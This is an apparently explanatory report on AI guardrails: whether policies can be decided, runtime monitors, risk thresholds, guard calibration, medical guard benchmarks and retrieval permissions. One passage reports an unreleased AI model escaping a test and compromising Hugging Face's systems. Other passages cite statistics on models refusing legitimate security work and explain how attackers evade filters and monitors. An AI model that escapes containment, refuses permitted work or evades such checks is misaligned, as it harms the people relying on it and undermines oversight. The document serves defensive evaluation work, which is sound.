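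Suppose a rule forbids a coding assistant from writing any program that would ever delete a database. A checker that must judge every program from its text cannot enforce this rule without error, because an attacker can write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own text. The program deletes the database if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so the checker is wrong either way. Amer and colleagues prove a more general result, a version of Rice's 1953 theorem. Any rule that judges programs purely by their actions is undecidable unless it permits all programs or forbids all of them.

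Programs can also be hard to judge without any such trick. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved it when the paper appeared in November 2026. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so any feasible test run will end without the forbidden action.

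Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation of a rule of the form "never do this", but no length of run can confirm every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle shows that two other common requirements are harder to check. A program's published output must not depend on a secret, and every request must eventually get an answer. For either requirement, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require a visible action at a definite point, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts, because a finite record can establish that the action happened.

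The deepest rules concern what a message will lead its reader to do. To analyse them, Amer and colleagues assume an idealised reader that exactly carries out any program a message describes, with unlimited time and memory. Predicting this reader's actions is at least as hard as predicting what programs do, so a rule against messages that lead it to a harmful action is undecidable.

A patient is nothing like this reader, and Amer and colleagues say their result is not a theorem about persuasion. It also doesn't automatically cover an AI agent that reads a malicious document, since an agent vulnerable to hidden instructions may still not execute every program faithfully. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the clinic's rule against dose advice could have an exact guard. Nobody has defined "telling a patient to change a dose" precisely enough to sort every possible sentence, which is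 a more immediate obstacle. Any definition simple enough for software to apply exactly will probably misjudge some sentences that a pharmacist would judge correctly.

### Why a monitor can succeed where a reader fails

Software can check a program as it runs instead of judging it from its text. Amer and colleagues call such a check a *monitor*. Before each action, the monitor compares the action with the rule and either allows it or stops the program.

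This makes the database rule easy to enforce. The monitor stops the program only when its next action is a deletion. It doesn't have to predict anything, so it can let the Goldbach program search indefinitely. It prevents every deletion and never interrupts a harmless program. Permission checks on tool calls can be exact for the same reason, unlike checks on prose.

A rule can be enforced without error only if someone has specified the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one of them. Hamlen and colleagues separate two reasons for failure that people often confuse. A mechanism may lack the computing power to work out that a violation is coming, though a different mechanism might succeed. It may also lack the necessary information, and then no mechanism with the same view can succeed. In their example, a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk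 that a computer reads when it starts. A monitor that receives no signal when the program writes to the disk cannot enforce this rule, however much computing power it has.

A monitor also loses its advantage when the harm lies in the content of a text. It can detect that an agent is about to send an email, but to enforce a rule against false statements in emails, it must determine whether the statements are false before the email goes out, which is the same problem a guard has.

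*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) divides the rules for an assistant that handles email and payments by whether they can be enforced without error. A gate that checks each action in advance can exactly enforce a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, if it has a trustworthy clock. It can also exactly enforce a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws access. It can only partly enforce a rule against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list, because software can check the list, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judgment that may be wrong.

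Ray also proves that no gate of this kind can exactly enforce a rule that something must *eventually* happen, such as "a confirmation must follow every payment". The gate has to allow or block the payment before any confirmation can arrive. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied. An operator can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

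Even an exact gate enforces only the rules in its code. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate compiled from written policies and reports that attacks fell to exactly 0 percent in one setting. In another, which used an airline's rules, an independent checker found that 2 of the 28 changes the agent made still broke the policy.

### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at some maximum length, so they can produce only a finite number of texts. In principle, a guard could look up each output in a complete table of correct verdicts, so an exact guard exists for every length limit, even when the policy is undecidable in general. Such a table is hardly practical, since lower-case letters and spaces alone can form about 10<sup>143</sup> texts of 100 characters. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct the right guard for every limit. But Amer and colleagues add that none of this proves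 that an exact guard for a particular product is unavailable, or even that it would require much computation.

Other research addresses how much computing time a check needs. Pérez-Acle considers programs with a fixed time limit. A checker can always judge such a program correctly by running it until the limit. But any checker that finishes much sooner will be wrong about a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. A check that is always right therefore can't be substantially faster, in the worst case, than running the program in a sealed-off environment. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a related result about prompt filters under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the main model has time to solve and the filter does not.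 Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Their result shows that some models have no efficient filter, but it doesn't show that this is true of today's models.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, of the American standards agency NIST, makes the stronger claim that no robust guardrails exist, even for models that accept prompts of limited length. The claim is based on Gödel's theorem, but it is hard to reconcile with the lookup table, and the proof does not seem to support it. The statement that Vassilev's checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt, not about whether the policy forbids the prompt. A filter that blocks exactly the prompts containing the word "bomb" cannot verify many such statements, yet it enforces its own rule without error.

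The theorem also sets no lower limit on how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use. A guard can err on infinitely many texts and still have a tiny error rate if those texts almost never occur. For any pattern of use, a finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the model's output. Under any policy, a guard that stores the correct verdict for each of these texts and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1 percent of the time. Finding all those verdicts may be very difficult, but it is consistent with the theorem. Operators therefore still have to measure error rates.

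Pérez-Acle's simulations illustrate how rare the hard cases can be. The study generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones. With 32 steps it missed 0.2 percent, and with 128 steps it missed none among programs of any length. The figures exclude programs that the study could not classify, which may well include the hardest ones. Results from random programs are also weak evidence about programs that a coding assistant writes, and weaker evidence about those that an attacker writes.

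### Expected loss under deliberate misuse

Attackers look for the rare outputs on which a guard fails, so a low average error rate does not limit the damage they can do. Amer and colleagues express this as a simple bound. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then obtains a forbidden output that the guard passes, and λ the least loss that such an output causes. If no use produces a negative loss, then

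expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

If the clinic's assistant could look up records, one conversation in 10,000 might come from someone trying to extract another patient's file. If one attempt in 20 succeeded and each disclosure cost the clinic at least $20,000, a million conversations would include an average of 100 attempts and five disclosures. The expected loss would be at least $100,000, or 10 cents per conversation.

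Five failures in a million conversations would look excellent in a report on average performance. But if attackers share wording that always gets past the guard, σ, their success rate, rises to 1 and the expected loss reaches $2 million, even though the guard still fails in only one conversation in 10,000.

The bound does not depend on undecidability, and it also applies to a badly built guard for an easy rule. The clinic would have to estimate all three numbers, because the theorem does not supply them. A sound guard would make σ zero, but a σ of zero does not show that a guard is sound, because it means only that one attacker failed to get anything past it.

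### Whether blocking more is safer

Since an exact guard is sometimes impossible, an operator might block anything doubtful and accept the false blocks for the sake of safety. Amer and colleagues object to treating those blocks as harmless. Their objection is ethical and separate from their proof, which counts the permitted texts that a sound guard blocks but does not show that any of them is valuable.

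They argue that withholding information can itself cause harm. A research tool might suppress a hypothesis that would have led to a remedy, or a security tool might suppress an unfamiliar technique that would have revealed a weakness. They present these as possibilities, not documented cases. The clinic's original dose rule could cause the same kind of harm, since it would prevent the assistant from telling a patient with a swollen face to stop taking a new drug. Anyone who claims a system is safe should therefore have to consider what it withholds as well as what it lets through.

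The theorem supports this argument only under a demanding condition. A vendor might promise a sound guard that also never withholds a permitted text someone needs for their safety. If any permitted text could be the one needed, the guard has to pass them all, so it has to be exact. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker promise may be enough, because several texts can often meet the same need. The patient with the swollen face needs only one clear warning, so it doesn't matter if the guard blocks a hundred other wordings. Most operators could probably settle for this weaker promise, so the case against overblocking rests mainly on its practical consequences.

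One such case arose in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, the commercial model that Hugging Face first used to investigate the breach refused to help. The technology news site CTech reports that the investigators switched to an open model on their own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours. CTech blames commercial guardrails, but Cisco Talos writes that the model refused, so the refusal may have come from the model's training rather than a separate check.

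Trained refusals cause this problem elsewhere. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 real examples from an American student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused legitimate requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral language. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help making systems harder to attack. Telling the model that the user had permission increased refusals.

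Loosening restrictions can do harm too, as CTech also points out, because a model that helps a researcher understand an attack could help a criminal improve it. Amer and colleagues do not argue for removing restrictions, and they give no method for weighing the two harms. They ask whoever sets a policy to state which errors are acceptable, how often and against what kind of attacker, and to give someone the authority to review the results. That reviewer needs access to the blocked outputs, because a guard can block a message that would have exposed a fault in its rule. Telling users that outputs are filtered does not show them what they have lost.

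## Risk scores and thresholds

If a guard outputs a number instead of only "safe" or "unsafe", the operator can adjust the threshold at which the system acts to reflect which errors are acceptable. The right threshold depends on what the number measures, how far the operator can trust it, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Three numbers called risk

Developers use the word "risk" for three different quantities:

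- *Probability* is the chance that a text breaks a rule.
- *Severity* is how much harm the text would do if it did break the rule.
- *Expected harm* is the probability multiplied by the severity.

Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts two answers, one about a vitamin tablet and one about warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding at the wrong dose. The vitamin answer has a 40 percent chance of breaking the rule against dose advice, and a mistake would do one unit of harm. The warfarin answer has only a 3 percent chance, but a mistake would do 500 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.4 units for the vitamin answer and 15 units for the warfarin answer, but a guard that ranked them by probability alone would hold back the vitamin answer instead of the warfarin answer.

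Most guard models output the probability that a rule has been broken, so a violation that would do only trivial harm can still score 95 percent. An operator can account for severity by setting lower thresholds for more dangerous subjects, or by grading severity separately, as the medical system CareGuardAI does. Neither approach predicts what a patient would do after reading the answer, which requires a different kind of check.

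### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a text breaks the rule, C<sub>block</sub> the cost of a false block and C<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a miss. Blocking the text is a mistake only if the text is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C<sub>block</sub>. The expected cost of passing it is p × C<sub>miss</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when

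p × C<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − p) × C<sub>block</sub>,

which rearranges to

p > C<sub>block</sub> / (C<sub>block</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false block. If they are equally bad, the guard should block anything more likely than not to break the rule. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 percent.

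A threshold of 2 percent means blocking some texts that are 98 percent likely to be harmless. This is reasonable when a false block only sends a patient to a leaflet. It is much less reasonable when the patient has a swollen face and the blocked answer would have told them to stop taking a drug. A false block could then be as bad as a miss, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. The clinic therefore probably needs several thresholds, and someone with medical knowledge has to estimate how bad each kind of error would be to set them.

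### Whether a score can be taken at face value

The formula works only if p is a real probability. A guard is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated guard gives each of 100 texts a 20 percent chance of breaking a rule, about 20 of them will break it.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort a guard's verdicts into bins by how confident the guard was, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

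ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95 percent confidence and gets 68 of them (85 percent) right. It gives another 20 with 60 percent confidence and gets 12 (60 percent) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90 percent confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 percent on users' messages and 11.4 percent on models' answers. The researchers consider an ECE above 10 percent poor.

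Newer guards can do better, but accuracy and calibration do not always improve together. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75 percent for its own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards, but it more often made errors with over 90 percent confidence. These errors are especially damaging because no sensible threshold will correct them.

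Guards that reason before they answer can also produce scores that are hard to use with a threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a reasoning guard put 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, leaving almost none in between for a threshold to separate. When limited to blocking 1 percent of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A guard that output only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3 percent, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5 percent. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.5 apply complicated policies in SafePyramid, so an operator may have to choose between better verdicts and more useful scores.

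*Temperature scaling* corrects a guard's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled examples, before converting them into probabilities. This makes an overconfident guard's scores less extreme but keeps them in the same order. It can't separate a mild remark from a serious threat if the guard gives both the same score.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the scores near 2 percent are right, because the measure averages over all the bins. An operator with enough labelled messages can avoid relying on the probabilities by testing several thresholds on those messages and choosing the one whose errors do the least total harm.

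Operators can also refer uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a false block carries a loss of 1, a miss carries a loss of 50, and review by someone who is always right carries a loss of 0.2. Passing a text has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that the text is harmful, is below 0.2/50, or 0.4 percent. Blocking has the lowest expected loss when p is above 80 percent, because the expected loss from a false block is then below 0.2. Everything in between should go to the reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes and get tired, so the range worth referring would be narrower.

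*UniGuard* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a small guard decided alone only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. Without the paper's calibration method, the guard performed well on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer cases on new kinds of input. With the method, a threshold tuned on one set of examples remained useful on others.

### Four guards on dangerous medical questions

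*MedHarm*, a benchmark from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), shows how differently existing guards balance the two errors. It contains 1,100 harmful medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical training removed the implausible ones and rewrote the rest. Some queries ask for harmful information directly. Others present the request as fiction or as professional work, and the professional ones make up about 40 percent. The researchers graded 451 queries as critical, 450 as high risk, 162 as medium and 37 as low.

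The harmless queries were 1,000 questions from a dataset based on the American medical licensing exam. Four guards were then run on both sets.

| Guard | Harmful queries blocked, of 1,100 | Harmless questions blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 (98.6%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) |
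| OpenAI's moderation model | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The percentages in the table above are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper's main table gives 97.5 percent for Granite Guardian and 98.5 percent for ShieldGemma, which don't match those counts. Its appendix also gives lower false-block rates of 6.4 percent for Llama Guard, 1.3 percent for ShieldGemma and 0.1 percent for OpenAI's model. The discrepancy matters most for ShieldGemma, which looks worse than Granite Guardian on both errors in the table above but has far fewer false blocks in the appendix.

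The comparison also covers only one setting for each guard. ShieldGemma blocked a query when it estimated the probability of a violation at more than 50 percent. That threshold is right only if missing a harmful query is as bad as blocking a harmless one, and few clinics would accept that for a query about poisoning. A lower threshold would catch more harmful queries and block more harmless ones, but Li and colleagues do not report how many.

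Exam questions are an imperfect substitute for patients' messages because they are long, formal and written for doctors. The paper's examples of wrongly blocked questions concern end-of-life care, intensive care sedation and toxicology, where legitimate work involves the same drugs and effects as the harmful queries. A hospital pharmacist would probably have more questions wrongly blocked than a patient asking about appointments.

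### What the guards added to the models

Li and colleagues also placed guards in front of five language models, so that a flagged query got a standard refusal and never reached the model. A GPT-5 model judged each response to the 1,100 harmful queries. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses and a score out of 100 for *safe helpfulness*, which is higher when a response withholds the dangerous details but still gives useful guidance.

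| Main model | Unsafe: no guard | Unsafe: Llama Guard | Unsafe: OpenAI moderation | Helpfulness: no guard | Helpfulness: Llama Guard | Helpfulness: OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 96.2 | 1.3 | 50.8 |
| Med-V1 3B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 85.4 | 1.3 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 81.3 | 1.3 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 65.3 | 1.3 | 33.2 |
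| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8 | 0.1 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 1.3 | 19.7 |

Llama Guard almost eliminated unsafe responses, even from OpenBioLLM, a medical model that responded unsafely to most of the harmful queries without it. But it cut Llama 3.1's helpfulness score from 96.2 to 1.3.

The score fell because a bare refusal earns zero, and the guard gave one to 98.6 percent of the queries. The remaining 1.4 percent could add little more than one point, however good the model's responses were, so every model ended up with the same score. The score covers only harmful queries, so the fall doesn't show that the guard handles ordinary patients' queries badly.

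The result shows a fault in the fallback. Someone who asks about a fatal overdose may be in danger. Without the guard, Llama 3.1 usually refused to give the details but offered guidance. The guard replaced this with a stock sentence. A clinic could keep the guard and write a better fallback, such as one that gives the phone numbers of a crisis line and a poisons centre.

OpenAI's moderation model did even less for Llama 3.1. It blocked 46 percent of the harmful queries and almost halved the helpfulness score, but the rate of unsafe responses stayed at 1.6 percent. It seems to have blocked queries that Llama would have handled safely anyway, and passed nearly all of those that Llama answered unsafely. A guard's catch rate is therefore a poor measure of how much safer it makes a product, so the operator has to test the guard and the model together.

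### When harmful queries are rare

More than half the queries in MedHarm's test of the guards were harmful, whereas a clinic might receive one harmful query in a thousand. The next table applies the measured error rates to a million queries, of which 1,000 are harmful. The last row is a weighted total of all mistakes, counting each false block as 1 and each miss as 50.

| | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation model |
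|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries blocked | 0 | 986 | 460 |
| Harmful queries missed | 1,000 | 14 | 540 |
| Harmless queries blocked | 0 | 73,926 | 1,998 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | – | 1.3% | 18.7% |
| Total cost | 50,000 | 74,626 | 28,998 |

Only about 1.3 percent of the queries Llama Guard blocks are harmful, compared with about 19 percent for the moderation model. With these error weights, Llama Guard is worse than no guard at all. The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion, because a block is worthwhile only if the query has at least a 2 percent chance of being harmful, and the average query Llama Guard blocks is below that threshold.

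The ranking depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. Llama Guard becomes better than no guard when a miss is more than about 75 times as bad, and better than the moderation model at about 137 times. A clinic might well judge that helping one poisoner is worse than blocking 137 ordinary questions.

The 19 percent figure is also uncertain because the moderation model blocked only two of the 1,000 harmless questions. A 95 percent confidence interval for its false-block rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent, so the share of blocks that are correct could be anywhere from about 6 to 66 percent. An operator who expects harmful queries to be rare needs a much larger sample of harmless ones to estimate this share precisely.

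The harm from a miss also depends on the model behind the guard. Suppose an unsafe response is 50 times as bad as a false block. Llama 3.1 gave unsafe responses to 1.6 percent of the harmful queries, so a miss is on average only 0.8 times as bad as a false block, and the threshold rises to 1/1.8, or about 56 percent. OpenBioLLM gave unsafe responses to 61.8 percent, so a miss is about 31 times as bad as a false block, and the threshold is about 3 percent. The same guard should therefore be much stricter in front of OpenBioLLM. This calculation assumes that harmful queries a guard scores low are no more likely than others to get an unsafe response, which the results for OpenAI's moderation model call into question.

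The rarity of harmful messages also affects calibration. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are harmful, and it gives a message a score of 90 percent. In the test set, the odds that the message is harmful are 9 to 1. At a clinic where one message in 1,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 percent. To catch messages with at least a 2 percent chance of being harmful, the clinic would have to set its threshold at about 95 percent on the original scale. An operator who set the threshold at the formula's 2 percent would block far too many messages.

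### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Guards like those in MedHarm usually check a complete text, which may be too late when the patient reads the answer as the model writes it. Such a guard could check the unfinished answer repeatedly, but running a second large model each time takes a lot of compute.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, describe a guard from Alibaba that avoids much of this work by using the main model's own computation. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the text passes through many layers of calculation, and every layer produces a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has extracted from the text so far. PGuard works on these lists in four steps:

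1. It copies the lists from a few chosen layers, usually three, without changing them.
2. It combines them, giving more weight to the layers that are most informative at that point in the text.
3. A small classifier turns the result into a probability for each of 29 categories of harm, such as drug crimes, privacy violations and unqualified medical advice.
4. If any probability reaches the threshold for its category, PGuard flags the text. The operator's software can then stop the answer, report it or steer it elsewhere.

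PGuard is a guardrail in the engineering sense because it has its own weights and doesn't change the main model's, although it depends on that model's internal workings. Its simplest version evaluates each token's position separately. Two others also keep a running summary of the earlier text, which generally helps with answers, where a harm may emerge over several sentences. With a main model of nine billion parameters, the best version with a summary had an F1 score of 0.860 on answers, compared with 0.795 for the simplest version. On users' messages, PGuard scored 0.836, about the same as the 0.834 for the version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it appears.

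Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3 percent within the first tenth of the text and 92.3 percent within the first fifth, so patients would see only the beginning of most of these answers. These figures exclude the unsafe answers it missed.

With a main model of 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced the amount of text the servers produced per second by only 0.82 to 2.26 percent, depending on the version and the length of the input. Adding a separate large guard model raised the cost of running the system to as much as 2.7 times the original. Lin and colleagues limit PGuard's slowdown partly by calculating a score only at every tenth token, so the software may take up to nine more tokens to detect a problem.

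PGuard needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a clinic that rents a model through an online interface can't add it. A developer who changes the main model has to choose the layers again and retrain the guard.

Lin and colleagues used labelled examples to set a separate threshold for each category. In one version, the thresholds on users' messages were 74 percent for dangerous weapons, 54 percent for medical advice and 11 percent for legal advice. These seem to reflect how each category's scores behaved in testing, not how much harm a missed message could do, because weapons would then presumably have the lowest threshold. A clinic that wanted thresholds based on harm would have to set its own.

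The rate of false blocks also varied greatly with the kind of message. The same version flagged 0.37 percent of the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset but 7.14 percent of the messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that the researchers also treated as harmless. Some of the flagged WildChat messages may have deserved a flag. Still, a clinic that planned for the Alpaca rate of about one false block in 270 messages could see as many as one in 14.

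A second guard can remove some of these false blocks. In one test, PGuard flagged 0.215 percent of answers to Alpaca's instructions, and a slower guard that reviewed only those answers reduced the share blocked to 0.056 percent. The slower guard could not correct PGuard's misses because it received only flagged answers, so the faster guard in such a pair should have a low threshold.

None of these error rates gives much assurance about people who deliberately word their requests to keep the score low.

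### Scores in other languages

A clinic whose patients write in several languages can't assume that one threshold will work equally well in every language. Researchers have often found that safety measures are weaker outside English, especially in languages with little training data, but the pattern isn't uniform.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, by which they mean the refusals that training builds into models. They tested 61 model configurations from five families on 315 prompts in each of ten languages. They collected ten responses to each prompt, 1.9 million in all, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

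OpenAI's GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all those from xAI's Grok family and DeepSeek. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0 percent of responses in English were unsafe, compared with 12.3 percent in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests, and found that only 2.2 percent of the Grok responses showed a lack of comprehension.

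Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in which prompts were unusually hard in a given language. A few bad translations did distort the results, such as one that changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up. Models also behaved less consistently in languages with little training data, so a single test run per prompt is particularly unreliable for those languages.

For separate guard models, the training data seem to matter most. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, WildGuard had an average F1 score of 0.810 on six general tests of users' messages, but 0.726 on a test in 17 languages and 0.589 on another in 12 languages. Qwen3Guard scored about the same on the general tests (0.814) but higher on the multilingual ones (0.865 and 0.877). These gaps are too large for an operator to ignore, although they do not come from language alone, because the tests also contain different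 messages.

Training a guard on every language would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups with similar properties and translates the training examples into only 13 widely used languages, assuming that what the guard learns will transfer to the rest of each group. A clinic using such a guard would still need to test it on labelled messages in each of its patients' languages, because if scores were lower in one language, the guard would miss more harmful messages there at the same threshold.

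### A guard trained on medicine

General guards are also poor at recognising bad medical advice. An answer that tells a patient to take two drugs that interact dangerously may be polite and well meant, and contain nothing that resembles a crime. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents a guard for such cases. It checks an answer in three respects:

- **Safety:** could following the advice harm the patient or delay care? This covers wrong doses, dangerous combinations of drugs and missing warnings.
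- **Compliance:** does the answer break a law or professional requirement, for example by prescribing without authority?
- **Ethics:** does it violate someone's rights, for example by revealing confidential information or ignoring consent?

The guard receives the answer, the available facts about the patient and the criterion to apply. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason. Many of these checks take more than spotting suspicious language. In one example from the report, an answer recommends a statin to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 and cites an American guideline that excludes patients above 190. The guideline does not support the recommendation, though the drug may still be right for the patient. To teach the guard to find such errors, the developers first trained six specialised models for tasks such as applying rules, checking calculations and looking up evidence. They then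 trained a single guard on those models' outputs.

The developers tested the guard on 7,294 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, divided into 11 sets. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 87.4 out of 100, compared with 84.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the eight sets without images, it scored 86.5, while four general guards scored between 53.8 and 64.8. Doctors who reviewed 500 examples in each of the three areas agreed with at least 96 percent of the labels, so the test seems sound, although the guard's own developers built the test.

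The guard scored well below its average on drug interactions (59.1) and contraindications (63.1), which are conditions that make a drug unsafe for a particular patient. Random guessing would score about 50 on these balanced sets. No other model in the comparison did much better, and the best scores were 60.5 and 66.7. A clinic that bought a medical guard mainly to catch dangerous prescriptions would get much less protection than the overall score suggests.

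The correct label is also "unsafe" when missing or conflicting information leaves a significant safety concern unresolved. This rule is cautious, but patients often don't mention their other medicines or their kidney function, so the guard could block many sound answers. The test is a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice because half of its answers are unsafe by design.

The labels also omit severity. In the training examples on drug interactions, major, moderate and minor interactions all count as "unsafe". Ibuprofen can weaken some blood pressure tablets, but an occasional dose is much less dangerous than a combination that can stop the heart. If the clinic blocked every answer labelled "unsafe", it would treat the two alike. To set thresholds according to the harm an error could cause, it would have to add its own severity grades.

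## Limits on what the system retrieves and relies on

The unsafe statin answer in the MedGuard report cited a guideline that excluded the patient. A guard can check finished answers for such errors, but a clinic can also limit which documents the model receives and require the answer to follow from them. Four constraints do this, each at a different step.

| Constraint | What it decides | When it acts | A failure it cannot catch |
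|---|---|---|---|
| *Source admission* | Which documents enter the collection | Before anyone asks a question | An approved leaflet that later goes out of date |
| *Permission check* | Which of those documents this person may see | Ideally during the search | A permitted document that is wrong |
| *Sufficiency check* | Whether the documents found contain enough to answer | After the search, before the model writes | An answer that departs from good evidence |
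| *Support check* | Whether the documents back each claim in the answer | After the model writes, before the patient reads | A claim that repeats an error in its source |

Only the sufficiency check could detect that a patient's record lacks a kidney test the clinic needs to answer safely. The same record may come from an approved system, be accessible to the patient and support every claim in the answer, so it could pass the other checks.

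### Permissions before the search

A clinic's collection may hold letters about thousands of patients. The usual search picks the passages closest in meaning to the question. If a patient asks "what did my kidney test show?", most of those passages will be about other patients.

Checking the finished answer is the weakest way to stop a model from disclosing private documents it has retrieved. Once the model has read a stranger's letter, it can repeat the contents without the name, which leaves the check little to recognise them by. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that traditional permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes from text it has already received.

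Many systems instead search everything and discard forbidden passages before the model writes its answer, which still lets forbidden text into the system. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites one in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of queries. The figure seems to count text that entered the pipeline, and probably not text revealed in answers. But any model that ranks or summarises passages before the filter runs will have processed the forbidden ones too. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites the same research for the principle that permission checks must come before any learned component.

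Filtering after the search can also leave the model with too few passages. Suppose the software needs five and fetches ten to allow for discards. If more than half are forbidden, fewer than five remain. In general, software that fetches α times as many passages as it needs will have too few left if the forbidden share exceeds 1 − 1/α, according to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026). If 99 percent of the passages closest to the kidney question belonged to other patients, the software would have to fetch about 500 to keep five.

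The better design restricts the search itself to documents that the patient may see. In one study in the survey, enforcing permissions inside the database cut leakage between customers from two in 1,000 queries to none, which is thin evidence. The stronger argument is that the database compares exact labels, much like the permission checks on tool calls, and doesn't need to interpret language. Filters that infer permissions are less reliable. One that used AI to match passages to the user's role was right 85 percent of the time and did worse than a simple fixed filter. However, exact checks enforce a document's label even when it is wrong.

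Retrieval filters can also enforce outdated permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that copies each document's permissions into the search index when it adds the document, then uses them to filter results when someone asks a question. If a clinic later withdraws someone's access, the index may use the old permission until the next update. Checking the search results against the clinic's current permissions would catch this.

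When several people share a conversation, the software has to check each person's permissions. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes retrieving only documents that every active participant may see. If a patient's daughter joined the chat, the assistant could no longer retrieve letters that only the patient may read.

An operator could also describe the permissions in a prompt and let the model enforce them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turned questions into database queries under such rules, and found that the models that leaked less tended to refuse too many requests. No permission check can stop a nurse with legitimate access to a record from misusing its contents.

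### Removing patient identifiers

A permission check usually admits or excludes a whole document. *De-identification* removes identifying details from a permitted text before the model receives it. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as medical record numbers, from indirect ones, such as postcodes.

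A clinic's software might change "Rose Will, born 3 May 1951, record 40172, takes warfarin 5 mg" to "Patient A, aged 75, takes warfarin 5 mg" before sending it to the model. The model can still check for dangerous drug combinations, and the software can put the name back into the reply. An attacker cannot get the model to reveal a record number it never received. If another company runs the model, that company also receives less information about the patient.

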